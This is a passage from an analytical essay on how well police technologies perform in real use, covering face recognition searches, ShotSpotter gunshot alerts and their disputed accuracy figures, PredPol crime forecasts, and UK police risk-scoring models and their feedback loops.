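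CaraComp, summarising a report by the news site Patch, says that the department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face searches in 2025 and that about a third of them, more than 8,000, went ahead without a supervisor's review. Police usually cite human review as the safeguard when critics ask about false matches, and these searches lacked one layer of it. The unreviewed searches were not necessarily wrong, and many presumably led nowhere.

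Investigators also reportedly broke department policy by searching with public photographs of celebrities in place of pictures of suspects. The practice makes some sense if a suspect's picture is too poor to search and somebody thinks he looks like a celebrity. But the software then looks for people who resemble the celebrity, so its accuracy has almost nothing to do with whether it finds the suspect. Cuellar and colleagues cite a documented case of a police officer pasting features from clear photographs onto a poor picture of a suspect before searching. No benchmark includes images like these, so benchmark results would not apply to them.

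The inspectors' report includes an August 2025 letter in which the Legal Aid Society describes Trevis Williams's arrest and questions which photographs police are searching. The department's policy, *Facial recognition*, describes comparing a suspect's image with arrest and parole photographs. The letter quotes a rule that bars searches of other collections unless one of three senior officials approves a specific case (Legal Aid Society, 2025). In a press release, the Society alleges that a unit of the Intelligence Division produced matches after the department's main face recognition unit had found none, and that it did not properly document its searches (Legal Aid Society, 2025). The press release also says that the fire department ran a search for police using Clearview AI and driving licence photographs, in a misdemeanour case arising from a protest.

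The alleged second searches would be a particularly risky use of the software. When a search of arrest photographs finds nobody, one likely reason is that the culprit has never been arrested in the city. A larger collection may well contain the culprit, but it will also contain closer lookalikes, and the lineup experiment suggests that witnesses find them more convincing. A match from the second search therefore needs more supporting evidence than a match from the first. The department says it is reviewing the inspectors' report.

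### Whether the benchmark was wrong

None of these arrests shows that NIST measured the algorithms incorrectly. Its tests are good for comparing products and measuring how often they fail on reasonably clear pictures at a stated threshold. The critics are right that those error rates do not apply to blurred images or to collections of billions of faces. But testing with better pictures and a larger database would not have predicted the arrests either, because police could still have picked a stranger from the top of a list, or from ninth place, and shown that face to a witness.

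It is a mistake to treat the benchmark as a forecast of what happens to people. According to its policy document, the New York police department rewrote the section on unequal effects in November 2023 to reflect "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology". More accurate software can reduce unequal effects, but the department could not know by how much without checking whom its officers arrested after a search and on what other evidence.

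Police could test the whole process using solved cases. They could remove the culprit's photographs from the database in some of the cases, run the searches, and give the resulting candidates to their own examiners without saying which cases had been altered. Volunteers who had watched a video of a staged crime could then view lineups containing the faces the examiners chose. To turn the results into a forecast, a department would also need to know how often the culprit is in its database in real searches, which it could begin to estimate by recording the outcome of each search.

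## Gunshot detection: 97% accurate or 13% confirmed

A face recognition test works because the testers know who is in each picture, but nobody has a record of what caused each loud bang in a city at night. More than 160 American cities use the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, according to its maker's website, as cited in FOX 5 NY's *Most alerts from the NYPD's gunfire detection system are unconfirmed shootings*. The maker says it is 97% accurate, but in June 2023, New York police could confirm a shooting after only 13% of its alerts. Both figures describe the system in real use. They differ mainly because the company counts alerts after which officers found nothing as correct unless someone disputes them, while critics tend to count them as false.

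### From a bang to an alert

ShotSpotter's sensors are microphones spread across a neighbourhood. When a loud, sudden sound reaches several of them, the system compares the arrival times. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so if one sensor picks up a bang a tenth of a second before another, the source is about 34 metres closer to the first. That puts it on a curve between the two sensors. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the bang came from the point where the curves cross. The system also uses the angle from which the sound arrived.

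Software filters out sounds that are clearly not gunfire. An employee at one of the company's review centres listens to each remaining sound, looks at the shape of its sound wave, and either dismisses it or sends police an alert. The company aims to finish this process within 60 seconds, and in New York in June 2023 it averaged 43 seconds. The accuracy figures therefore measure the combined performance of the software and a human reviewer working quickly.

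### What the 97% counts

The company, now called SoundThinking, paid a consultancy to check its figures. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and reports an overall accuracy of 97.69%. It reports a false positive rate of 0.36%, below the 0.5% the company claimed.

The company calculates this "false positive rate" by dividing its false alerts by all its alerts, so a rate of 0.5% amounts to a claim of 99.5% precision. The FPIR in face recognition is a different measure. Its equivalent here would be the share of fireworks, backfires and other bangs that wrongly produce an alert.

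ShotSpotter's count of false alerts depends on police reporting them. When a client reports a possible error, the company opens a ticket, reviews the incident and decides whether it made a mistake. An alert that nobody disputes counts as correct, even if nobody fired a gun. Edgeworth Analytics checked that ShotSpotter's monthly scorecards matched the company's underlying data and recalculated the percentages, but the data Edgeworth requested did not include recordings or police reports.

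Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts and the company accepts four as false after complaints from police. The company's false positive rate is 0.4%, but that leaves out any false alerts that police didn't recognise or report.

| Share of false alerts that police report | False alerts in 1,000 | True precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 40 | 96% |
| 1 in 50 | 200 | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 60% |

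An officer who finds an empty street can't easily tell whether the sound was a gunshot or a firework. Even an officer who is sure it was a firework gains little by filing a complaint, so officers may well report only a small share of false alerts.

To check whether clients who rarely report errors had inflated the average, Edgeworth Analytics removed roughly the tenth of clients who reported least. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, for example from 97.39% to 96.65% in 2019. A few clients with unusually few reports were therefore not responsible for the high average, but the test cannot detect underreporting that all clients share. If every police force reported only one in every hundred of its false alerts, 40% of alerts could be wrong and removing the forces that reported least would still change almost nothing.

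Removing the clients that reported very few errors raised the recorded error rate from 2.6% to 3.35%, an increase of more than a quarter. If Edgeworth Analytics pooled all the alerts, those clients must have received at least a fifth of them. Some of ShotSpotter's heavier users therefore reported very few errors, either because the system worked unusually well for them or because they didn't bother to report its mistakes.

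Missed shots are also hard to count, because police learn of them only if someone is hurt, calls 911 or finds evidence. Even so, about 85% of the recorded errors were shots the system missed, dismissed or put in the wrong place. Police presumably reported these more often because a victim or a shell casing proves there was a shot. The count also excludes gunfire indoors and from very small weapons, which the company does not promise to detect.

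### What officers found in New York and Chicago

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* examined what happened after alerts in July and September 2022 and from January to June 2023. The auditors chose July 2022 because the system had performed worst that month by the measure in its contract, so the sample was not random. An alert counted as confirmed if police found a gun, ballistic evidence, video, a victim or an eyewitness, made an immediate arrest, or received a 911 call reporting a shooting.

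Officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts, depending on the month. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* reports 7,262 alerts that officers did not confirm over the eight months, and gives a full breakdown for June 2023.

| What officers concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
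| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

The 5% seriously undermines the company's claim, because it is ten times the advertised false positive rate and does not rely on counting unconfirmed alerts as false. June may produce more false alerts than other months, since people set off fireworks before Independence Day, and one city may not be typical. But the company's published rate would be too low if New York police recognised these false alerts without reporting them, or if the company rejected their reports.

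Police objected that the 13% covered only what officers found on their first visit. A victim might turn up at a hospital later, or a detective might find video. Counting this later evidence could raise the figure, but nobody knows by how much, because the department did not update its records when it appeared.

Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), a public defender office, obtained the same police records for a longer period. Officers confirmed 16.57% of 75,266 alerts between March 2015 and August 2024. The police spreadsheet marks each unconfirmed alert "FALSE", so the number of unconfirmed alerts is easy to misread as the number of false alerts.

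The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded a likely gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The standard was somewhat stricter than New York's, since a 911 call alone was not enough. The most common outcome code, "other police service", covers both a firework and an unexplained bang, so the data cannot show how many alerts police thought were wrong. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* quotes the inspectors as saying that police record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis" of the technology.

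BDS argues that similar confirmation rates in several cities undermine the company's explanation that police fail to find the evidence. I don't think the similarity undermines it, because if most gunfire leaves little evidence, police everywhere would have low confirmation rates.

### A score that false alerts can improve

New York's contract required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered. The parties calculated its score like this:

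score = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts every alert as a real shooting, so false alerts raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the system sent 105 alerts and missed or dismissed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts set off by firecrackers would have raised the score to the 90% target. There is no evidence that the company sent doubtful alerts to raise its score, but if it had, this could not have been detected from the score.

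A fairer calculation would count only confirmed shootings, since the missed shootings in the formula are also ones police could confirm. In July 2022, ShotSpotter sent 95 alerts in Manhattan and missed or dismissed 18 shootings, for a score of 84%. Police confirmed 20% of alerts across the city that month. If the share was the same in Manhattan, the system detected 19 confirmed shootings and failed to report 18, a detection rate of about 51%.

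Manhattan scored lowest of the boroughs, which the company blamed on noise and dense buildings in Harlem. It moved and replaced sensors, and every borough scored above 90% in the first half of 2023. But police confirmed only 8% to 13% of alerts in those months, so the detection rate could still have been much lower than the scores.

### How many alerts could be right

SoundThinking's main reply is that police may find no evidence of a real shot. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* points out that the shooter may pick up the casings, that some weapons leave less evidence than others, and that witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. Officers may also arrive late or have little time to search. All of this is true, and the sensors can add to the problem. If the system places a shot 60 metres from where it happened, officers may search the wrong place and find nothing.

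The company also argues that the alert is itself "digital evidence" of gunfire, because it comes with a recording, a time and a place. The recording could be good evidence if independent experts listened to it, but the alert alone cannot show that the software and the reviewer judged the sound correctly.

Based on the records for June 2023 in New York, precision was between 13% and 95%. The lower figure assumes that none of the unconfirmed alerts were gunshots, and the upper figure assumes that all of them were. Both limits are approximate, because a 911 caller can mistake a firework for a gun and an officer can wrongly dismiss a real shot. Still, the company's 99.5% is above this range.

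The estimate of precision, the share of alerts that are for real shootings, depends on how often police find evidence of a real shooting. If they find it half the time, the 122 confirmed alerts imply about 244 real ones, and precision is 26%. If they find it a quarter of the time, precision is 52%. For precision to reach 95%, police would have to find evidence after fewer than one in seven real shootings, even though a single 911 call counts as confirmation.

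A well-known estimate that seems to support such a low number relies on ShotSpotter's own data. A 2016 Brookings Institution study, which Edgeworth Analytics cites at the start of its audit, used that data to estimate that residents of Washington, DC, called 911 about only 12.4% of gunfire incidents. If half of the alerts the study treated as gunfire had been fireworks that nobody reported, the true share of shootings that led to a call would have been about 25%. Using the estimate to defend ShotSpotter's precision would therefore mean assuming that its alerts were accurate, which the company still needs to prove.

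Other evidence suggests that precision is well below 95%, at least at some times of year. BDS found that alerts in New York rose by 200–250% around 4 July and by 175–375% around New Year's Eve, while the share that police confirmed fell. Even a fairly good detector could behave like this. In an ordinary week with 100 gunshots and 200 fireworks, a hypothetical detector that reports 90% of gunshots and mistakes 5% of fireworks for gunshots would send 100 alerts, and 90% would be right. In a holiday week with 100 gunshots and 5,000 fireworks, it would send 340 alerts, 240% more, and only 26% would be right. Fireworks may not explain the whole increase in New York, because people also fire guns into the air on holidays.

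BDS also cites an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts that traced 16% of Boston's alerts to fireworks, balloons, vehicles and other ordinary noises, so precision there was at most about 84%. The true figure in most cities is probably well inside the range, because some unconfirmed alerts must be real shots and many others probably aren't. The published data don't support a more exact estimate.

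### What happens after an alert

A false alert sends armed officers to a street where they expect to find someone with a gun. Chicago police documented at least one stop after 2.1% of alerts, and these stops involved 1,740 people. Officers recovered a gun after 152 of the 1,056 alerts that led to a documented stop. The 2.1% is probably too low, because the inspectors could not match another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter to a particular alert. Many of the reports they sampled cited how often the system sent alerts in the area rather than a specific alert. Frequent false alerts could therefore make officers more suspicious of people in a neighbourhood even when no alert is active.

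BDS calculated that Black New Yorkers live in police precincts with 93% more unconfirmed alerts than the city average. The comptroller's auditors found that police had generally put sensors where confirmed shootings were most common. The disparity therefore does not show that the software treats neighbourhoods differently, but residents of those areas still experience most of the effects of its mistakes.

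A detector with low precision might still be worth having if it gets help to victims sooner. SoundThinking says, based on its own analysis, that during the period the inspectors studied, Chicago police learned from its alerts of more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911. If even a fraction of those victims survived because of an alert, that would be a substantial benefit.

The gain in speed was smaller than New York police had suggested. In published figures, officers reached alerts about five minutes sooner than 911 calls, but those calls included robberies, burglaries and other emergencies. The auditors compared alerts only with 911 calls about outdoor gunfire and found that officers reached the alerts 1 minute 38 seconds sooner. Police replied that this comparison leaves out the time a person takes to call. That is a fair objection, but the company takes 43 seconds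 to send an alert, which would offset part of that delay.

Studies of the sensors' effect on crime have been less encouraging. The Chicago inspectors cite research on 68 large metropolitan counties, which found no significant effect on gun homicides or on arrests for murder and weapons offences. They also cite a study in St Louis, where police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% but crime did not fall significantly because of the sensors. Calls to 911 about gunfire there fell by about 30% after police installed the sensors. If residents stop calling because they expect the sensors to alert police, police lose one of their few independent ways to check an alert or discover a missed shot.

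Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, quotes two 2026 reviews of the evidence. One concluded that the technology "has not resulted in consistent crime reduction", and the other found "an absence of evidence" that it improves public safety. Both reviews mostly covered ShotSpotter, whereas Phoenix uses a rival called FireFLY. Phoenix police say that response times in the areas with sensors fell from 18 minutes to 12, but this does not show how many of the alerts were gunfire.

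### Where the contracts stand

New York still uses ShotSpotter. The city's contract was due to end in December 2024, and in February 2025 the comptroller refused to register the renewal, citing procedural reasons that included an extra one-year option city rules did not allow. The comptroller said the audit played no part in the decision (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. An NYPD policy document (2026) still describes how alerts reach patrol officers.

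Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024. WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that homicides fell by about 29% citywide in 2025, and by about 32% in the neighbourhoods that had lost their sensors. Removing the sensors did not cause a surge in homicides, but the comparison cannot show whether homicides would have fallen further with them.

Nearly 72% of Chicago voters supported a replacement for ShotSpotter in November 2026 (WTTW News, *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). In a separate poll, 69% of residents thought a detector would probably speed up police responses, while 59% thought it would probably send officers to places where nobody had fired a gun. The city had planned to test one company's system in six police districts, but decided to test several after council members objected. On 18 November, the council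 gave the procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026).

Flock, a company known for its licence plate readers, sells a newer gunshot detector called Raven. Suffolk County, near New York City, has put off installing Flock's gunfire detection for a year (Werkmeister, 2026, *Suffolk delays plan to install Flock gunfire detection technology*). Phoenix, by contrast, voted in December 2026 to spend up to $6.1 million on another five years of FireFLY.

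### A test that could narrow the range

Chicago's procurement chief said the original trial would let the city "independently evaluate vendors' claims". A trial that counted how often officers find casings would lead to the same dispute over new products. A better trial would combine live-fire tests with a blind review of recordings.

In a live-fire test, police fire guns at known times and places and check which shots produce an alert. They should also set off fireworks and other loud noises, without telling the companies' reviewers which sounds are part of the test. This would measure how often each system detects gunfire and how often it reports other noises as gunfire. It would not show what share of alerts in ordinary use are real gunfire, because that depends on how often guns and fireworks go off in the city.

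For that, the city could take a random sample of real alerts and give the recordings to independent listeners. The listeners should not know what officers found, and the city should mix in recordings from the live-fire test to measure the listeners' own mistakes. If *q* is the share of sampled alerts that they judge to be gunfire, *s* is the share of known gunshots they recognise, and *f* is the share of known other noises they mistake for gunfire, then:

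precision = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the listeners judge 60% of the real alerts to be gunfire, recognise 95% of the known gunshots and mistake 10% of the other noises for gunfire. Precision would then be about 59%. With a sample of 400 alerts, the margin of error from sampling would be about six percentage points, which gives a much narrower range than 13% to 95%.

The result depends heavily on which fireworks the city uses in the test. Real false alerts have already got past the company's software and reviewer, so they sound more like gunfire than the average firework does. If the listeners would mistake 40% of these harder noises for gunfire, the same answers imply a precision of only 36%. The city should therefore calculate *f* from test noises that produced an alert, and it would need enough of them for a useful estimate.

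Testing several systems on the same streets would also help estimate how many real shots they miss. Suppose one system detects 80 confirmed shootings and another detects 60, including 48 that the first also detected. The first system therefore detected 80% of the second's shootings. If it detects the same share of all shootings, there were about 100, and both systems missed eight. The real number would probably be higher, because both systems are likely to miss quiet shots and shots behind tall buildings.

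## Predicting where crime will happen and who will offend

Police can compare a crime forecast with the crimes later recorded, whereas nobody knows for certain what caused most of the bangs picked up by a gunshot detector. But acting on the forecast can change that record, because officers may prevent the crime or find offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. This affects tools that forecast places as well as tools that score people.

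### How PredPol chooses places

PredPol, which its maker renamed Geolitica in 2021, marked small boxes on a map where it predicted crime during the next police shift. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe a model borrowed from the study of earthquakes. A burglary raises the chance of another in the same place soon afterwards, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby.

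The model divides a police area into squares of 150 by 150 metres and estimates the current rate of crime in each:

rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θωe^(−ωt)

μ is the box's long-run rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers, ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades, and *t* is the time since the past crime. Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary today then adds 0.02 expected crimes a day at first, and this extra risk halves about every seven days. The extra risk adds up to 0.2 expected crimes over time.

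The software re-estimated these numbers every morning from the previous 365 days of crime reports and showed police the 20 highest-ranked boxes. The list changed slowly. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97% of one day's boxes appeared again the next day, and 62% were still on the list a month later.

### The algorithm against human analysts

Mohler and colleagues compared the algorithm with police crime analysts in Kent, England, and in Los Angeles. In Kent, the algorithm and the analysts each picked 20 boxes per shift in each of two districts on 58 days in early 2013. Officers never saw the boxes, so patrols could not affect the result. In Los Angeles's Southwest division, the researchers randomly chose each day whether officers received the algorithm's boxes or the analysts', and scored each method on the days when officers had the other method's boxes.

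The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes. It includes boxes chosen at random and a simple map of crimes from the previous seven days.

| Area | Random boxes | Seven-day map | Analyst | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.1% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The algorithm correctly predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts, and the differences were statistically significant. The test was demanding in one respect, because it compared the algorithm with professionals at forecasting real future crimes. The algorithm also saved time, as the Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task.

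But beating the analysts was a fairly weak test, because none of them did significantly better than the seven-day map. A map of the previous year's crimes would have been a harder test, since the algorithm had a year of data and its boxes hardly moved. The only maps the trials compared it with covered the last three and seven days. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier work on homicide in Chicago in which a statistical model beat long-term maps, so the aftershock part of the algorithm may well improve its predictions, but the trials don't show by how much.

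### The claimed fall in crime

The researchers also ran a field trial over 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions. Officers received either the algorithm's boxes or the analyst's, chosen at random each day, and did not know that there were two kinds. Their main finding was that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%.

The researchers derived the 7.4% figure by relating the number of crimes each day to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that would mean 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that otherwise had 58, a reduction of 7.4%. The trial did not find 7.4% less crime on algorithm days than on analyst days, although CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that summarises research, describes the figure as a significant difference from patrols based on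 analysts' predictions.

The random draw decided which boxes officers received, but not how long they stayed. Officers went to the boxes when they had time between calls. They probably had less free time on days with a lot of crime, so more patrol minutes could coincide with less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. The relationship on analyst days was about half as strong and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error.

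The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In Southwest, 4.7% of crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes when officers were not patrolling them. Even if patrols had stopped all of those crimes, the division's total would have fallen by less than 5%. A 7.4% fall therefore requires a large effect outside the boxes. Such an effect is possible. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees a patrol may stop offending for some time, and other studies have found benefits in the streets around patrolled hot spots.

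The random draw does support comparing the number of crimes on each kind of day. Foothill had about 5.6 crimes a day under both methods, while North Hollywood had 8.7 on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. The trial covered so few days that it could easily have missed a real difference of a few per cent.

The trials are good evidence that the algorithm forecast crime better than the analysts did, but weak evidence that using it reduced crime. Two of the seven authors disclosed that they had co-founded PredPol, and three others that they sat on its board of advisors. According to Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, Kent Police had tested only the accuracy of the forecasts and later cancelled its contract, saying it had been "challenging" to show that the program reduced crime.

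### Plainfield: fewer than one prediction in 200

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, with crimes reported there between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime's type, place and shift. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

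The reporters used only boxes that no officer had visited, because when an officer visits a box and no crime occurs, the prediction may have been wrong or the visit may have deterred a crime. They asked 38 police departments for patrol records, but only Plainfield supplied enough to distinguish visited boxes from unvisited ones. Officers there had visited 129 of the 23,760 predicted boxes, and officials said that even those visits were coincidental because the department never used the software to direct patrols. Including the visited boxes made no significant difference to the results.

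The success rate was below 0.5% partly because the software made far more predictions than there were reported crimes to match. It made about 80 predictions a day, while the city had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in the whole period. Even if each of those crimes had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%.

The low rate therefore means little without a baseline, and The Markup did not calculate one. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and the reporters counted a crime as a match if it fell within a box 600 feet square. As a rough estimate, the same number of boxes placed at random would have matched about three of the 139 robberies and assaults, while the software's predictions matched 20. For burglary, random boxes would have matched about four of 116, and the software's predictions matched eight, a difference that could fairly easily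 be luck. The Markup describes the software as slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", which is about right for burglary but understates the results for robbery and assault.

The Plainfield result doesn't conflict with the developers' trials. Mohler and colleagues reported the share of crimes that fell inside a box, while The Markup's headline figure was the share of boxes that contained a crime. The table gives both measures for both studies.

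| | Crimes per 100 boxes | Share of crimes inside a box |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 2.6 | 9.8% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.0 | 4.7% |
| Plainfield | fewer than 0.5 | 10% |

The algorithm beat the analyst by the widest margin in Southwest, where about 99 boxes in 100 had no crime in them. Plainfield's 10% is less impressive than Maidstone's 9.8%, because Plainfield is much smaller and its boxes covered a much larger share of it.

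Random boxes are also too easy a baseline to beat, because any officer who has worked in a city for a year knows its worst streets. The Plainfield predictions covered only about 360 locations, so the software flagged the average location 66 times. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers there thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. The important baseline is again a map of past crimes. The Markup has published its data and code, so somebody could draw such a map from the crimes in the first half of the period and compare it with the software in the second half.

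Even a forecast that beats every baseline may not be much use to a patrol. In Plainfield, about one in 180 robbery or assault predictions was right, and each covered a shift of more than 11 hours. An officer who spent 20 minutes in each box would be present when the crime happened about once in 6,000 visits. The software could therefore help only by deterring crime, and Plainfield did not use it in a way that could have done that.

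The company still advertised Plainfield as a success. Its website quoted a police sergeant there who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted location and said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. A captain in the same department told The Markup that he didn't know of the incident and didn't believe the department had used the software often, "if at all". With 80 predictions a day, almost any method would produce a few close matches.

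Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the prediction code.

### What Los Angeles could not establish

Los Angeles used PredPol for longer and on a larger scale than the trial did, so its records should have shown whether the patrols worked. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (March 2019) tried to use those records to assess the patrols. On the department's main system, officers spent 41% more time in the boxes in 2018 than in 2017, and vehicle crime fell by 3%.

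The inspectors then found that the department's system and PredPol's recorded very different patrol times. In the Devonshire area, the department's system recorded 3,877 hours and PredPol's recorded 901. In Harbor, the department's recorded 9 hours and PredPol's recorded 373. One system relied on officers remembering to log in and out of a box, while the other tracked their cars automatically and seems to have counted some cars parked at police buildings. The inspectors could not reconcile the records and drew no conclusion about the effect on crime.

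Everyday use looked little like the trial. In January 2019, police cars made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, and 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute. Many were probably just officers driving past. The average visit lasted about three minutes, compared with 20 minutes in the trial. Even if the trial had proved that the patrols reduced crime, the city could not have assumed the same benefit from such short visits.

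### A violence predictor that failed before launch

Errors are more serious in tools that score people, because each error is about an identifiable person. The clearest example of a test stopping such a tool comes from the West Midlands in England. The area's police and crime commissioner (PCC), the elected official who oversees the force, publishes the papers of an ethics committee that reviews police data projects.

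West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) describes a model for predicting which people already known to the police would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next 24 months. The Home Office had asked for the model, and several police forces were partners. The model used crime, custody and intelligence records, including how often a person had been a victim and how closely they were linked to people already charged with such violence.

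The developers trained the model on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016. Their main measure was precision, the share of people flagged as high risk who went on to offend. Precision was 54% for the West Midlands and 74% for West Yorkshire. According to the briefing, the tool was "nearly ready for operationalisation" and inaccurate forecasts would have minimal impact on individual rights.

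By the following spring, the developers had rechecked their work and found coding errors. In West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020), a committee member said that the errors made the model "unviable", and that an inaccurate model could have led to people being sanctioned without any reasonable basis. The developers agreed that models need thorough evaluation before use, and began looking for a different way to frame the problem. West Midlands PCC's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022) listed the project as paused in November 2021.

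Pre-deployment testing succeeded here, since the mistake wasted some time and money but harmed nobody. However, the tool came fairly close to being used, even after an internal review had recommended trying other algorithms and choosing the variables more carefully. The impressive figures had come from testing on later data, which is good practice. Such a test can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training data, but it can repeat an error if the same faulty code prepares both sets of data.

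Even without the errors, the model's precision might have been lower than 54% when used on the real population. The internal review mentions training data in which one person in ten had the outcome. If the test data had the same mix, but only one in a hundred of all the people known to the police had the outcome, the same model's precision would have fallen to about 10%.

The committee asked whether, beyond the problem in the code, police data might lack the information needed to predict violence. Other projects in the area suggest this worry was reasonable. In July 2020, police analysts reported that they had tried to forecast violence from reports of community tension but found no useful link. They dropped the idea before building a model, and the committee commended them for it, according to the minutes in West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020). West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee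 recommendations* (2023) noted that the analysts themselves thought police data might be insufficient for another model of serious violence.

The committee also improved the way the developers reported results. For a separate model that looked for modern slavery in police records, a member had understood a figure of 60.6% to mean that the model would find about 60 cases in 100. The developers replied that 60.6% was the recall, the share of real cases that the model finds, and that the share it missed was 17.02%. But a model that finds 60.6% of real cases misses 39.4% of them, so the 17.02% was probably a share of all the records tested. The committee recommended using plain counts instead, showing how many people the model would flag out of a given total, how many of those flags would be wrong, and how many real cases it would miss.

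### Scores that police did use

Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, built at least 23 predictive models. Wilding and Burgess obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of them, covering 2017 to 2024, and gave them to the auditing firm Eticas. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people one burglary model flagged went on to offend.

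The force said that it had never deployed the burglary model and that an automated process had kept scoring it from an old file. If so, the model's errors harmed nobody, and the low figure may partly reflect out-of-date predictions. It would also mean that the force had tested a poor model and rightly decided not to use it.

The force's Offender Management App, designed to hold data on about 300,000 people, is a better guide to what police relied on. According to the latest figures, about three in four of the people it flags as likely offenders do offend, but it finds only one in three of those who offend. Officers who trust a high score will therefore usually be right, but if they take a low score as reassurance they will miss many future offenders.

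Two other models, which scored children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation, got worse after they entered use. They originally combined police records with Bristol City Council data, such as school absence and housing. Police wanted to cover five council areas but could not get the other councils to share their data, so they rebuilt the scores from police records alone. Staff noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were now missing from the results. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries.

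Any test of the original models became irrelevant when the data changed. The council had stopped using the models by about June 2023. When outside reviewers tried to test them, nobody could find the source code or the list of variables, so it is now impossible to say how accurate the scores were or whom they affected. Gary Davies, who ran the project for the council, said the effect was minimal because staff never relied on the scores. He also said that in the earlier, better period, most of the output "told you what you already knew".

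Wilding and Burgess report that Durham Constabulary was criticised for using sociodemographic data in its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which forecast who would reoffend. Such data may improve a forecast but also raise some people's scores simply because they are poor.

Los Angeles kept a simpler list of "chronic offenders", meant to identify the people most active in violent crime. Police gave people points for things such as violent arrests, gun arrests and contacts with police. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General found that, among those with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime and about half had no arrests for gun crime. Another 112 people were on the list with no points at all, apparently because some stations had ignored the formula and picked names themselves. The inspectors could not measure what the list achieved. Testing the formula would have been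 little help in predicting this, because police did not use the formula consistently.

### Forecasts that change their own results

Police can change how accurate a forecast appears by acting on it. If a patrol deters a burglar, a correct forecast looks wrong. Patrols can also find offences that nobody would have reported, which makes the forecast look better than it was and adds those offences to the data used for the next forecast.

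Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month, and police record 10 of them under ordinary patrols or 30 under extra patrols. If the extra patrols happen to go to the first neighbourhood, next month's data will show three times as much crime there as in the second. A model trained on those data will forecast more crime in the first neighbourhood, so the patrols will return, and the new records will appear to confirm its forecast. Checking the forecast against police records would not reveal that both neighbourhoods have the same number of offences. A member of the West Midlands committee, discussing a plan to forecast knife crime, called this a "self-fulfilling prophecy element".

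The strength of the feedback loop depends on the type of crime. Victims report most of the burglaries and car thefts that police know about, so extra patrols should affect those counts less than counts of drug offences. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General describes a second study of the Los Angeles trial, in which police made more arrests in the algorithm's boxes, but apparently only because there was more crime there. The study found no significant change in the proportion of minorities among those arrested. These findings give some reassurance about property crime over a short trial, but less about years of use or about drug offences.

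Lists of people can have the same feedback loop. In Los Angeles, contacts with police added points to a person's score, and being on the list gave officers a reason to make contact. The department later proposed to stop counting contacts. The West Midlands model was built to predict charges, which depend on what police investigate as well as on what people do.

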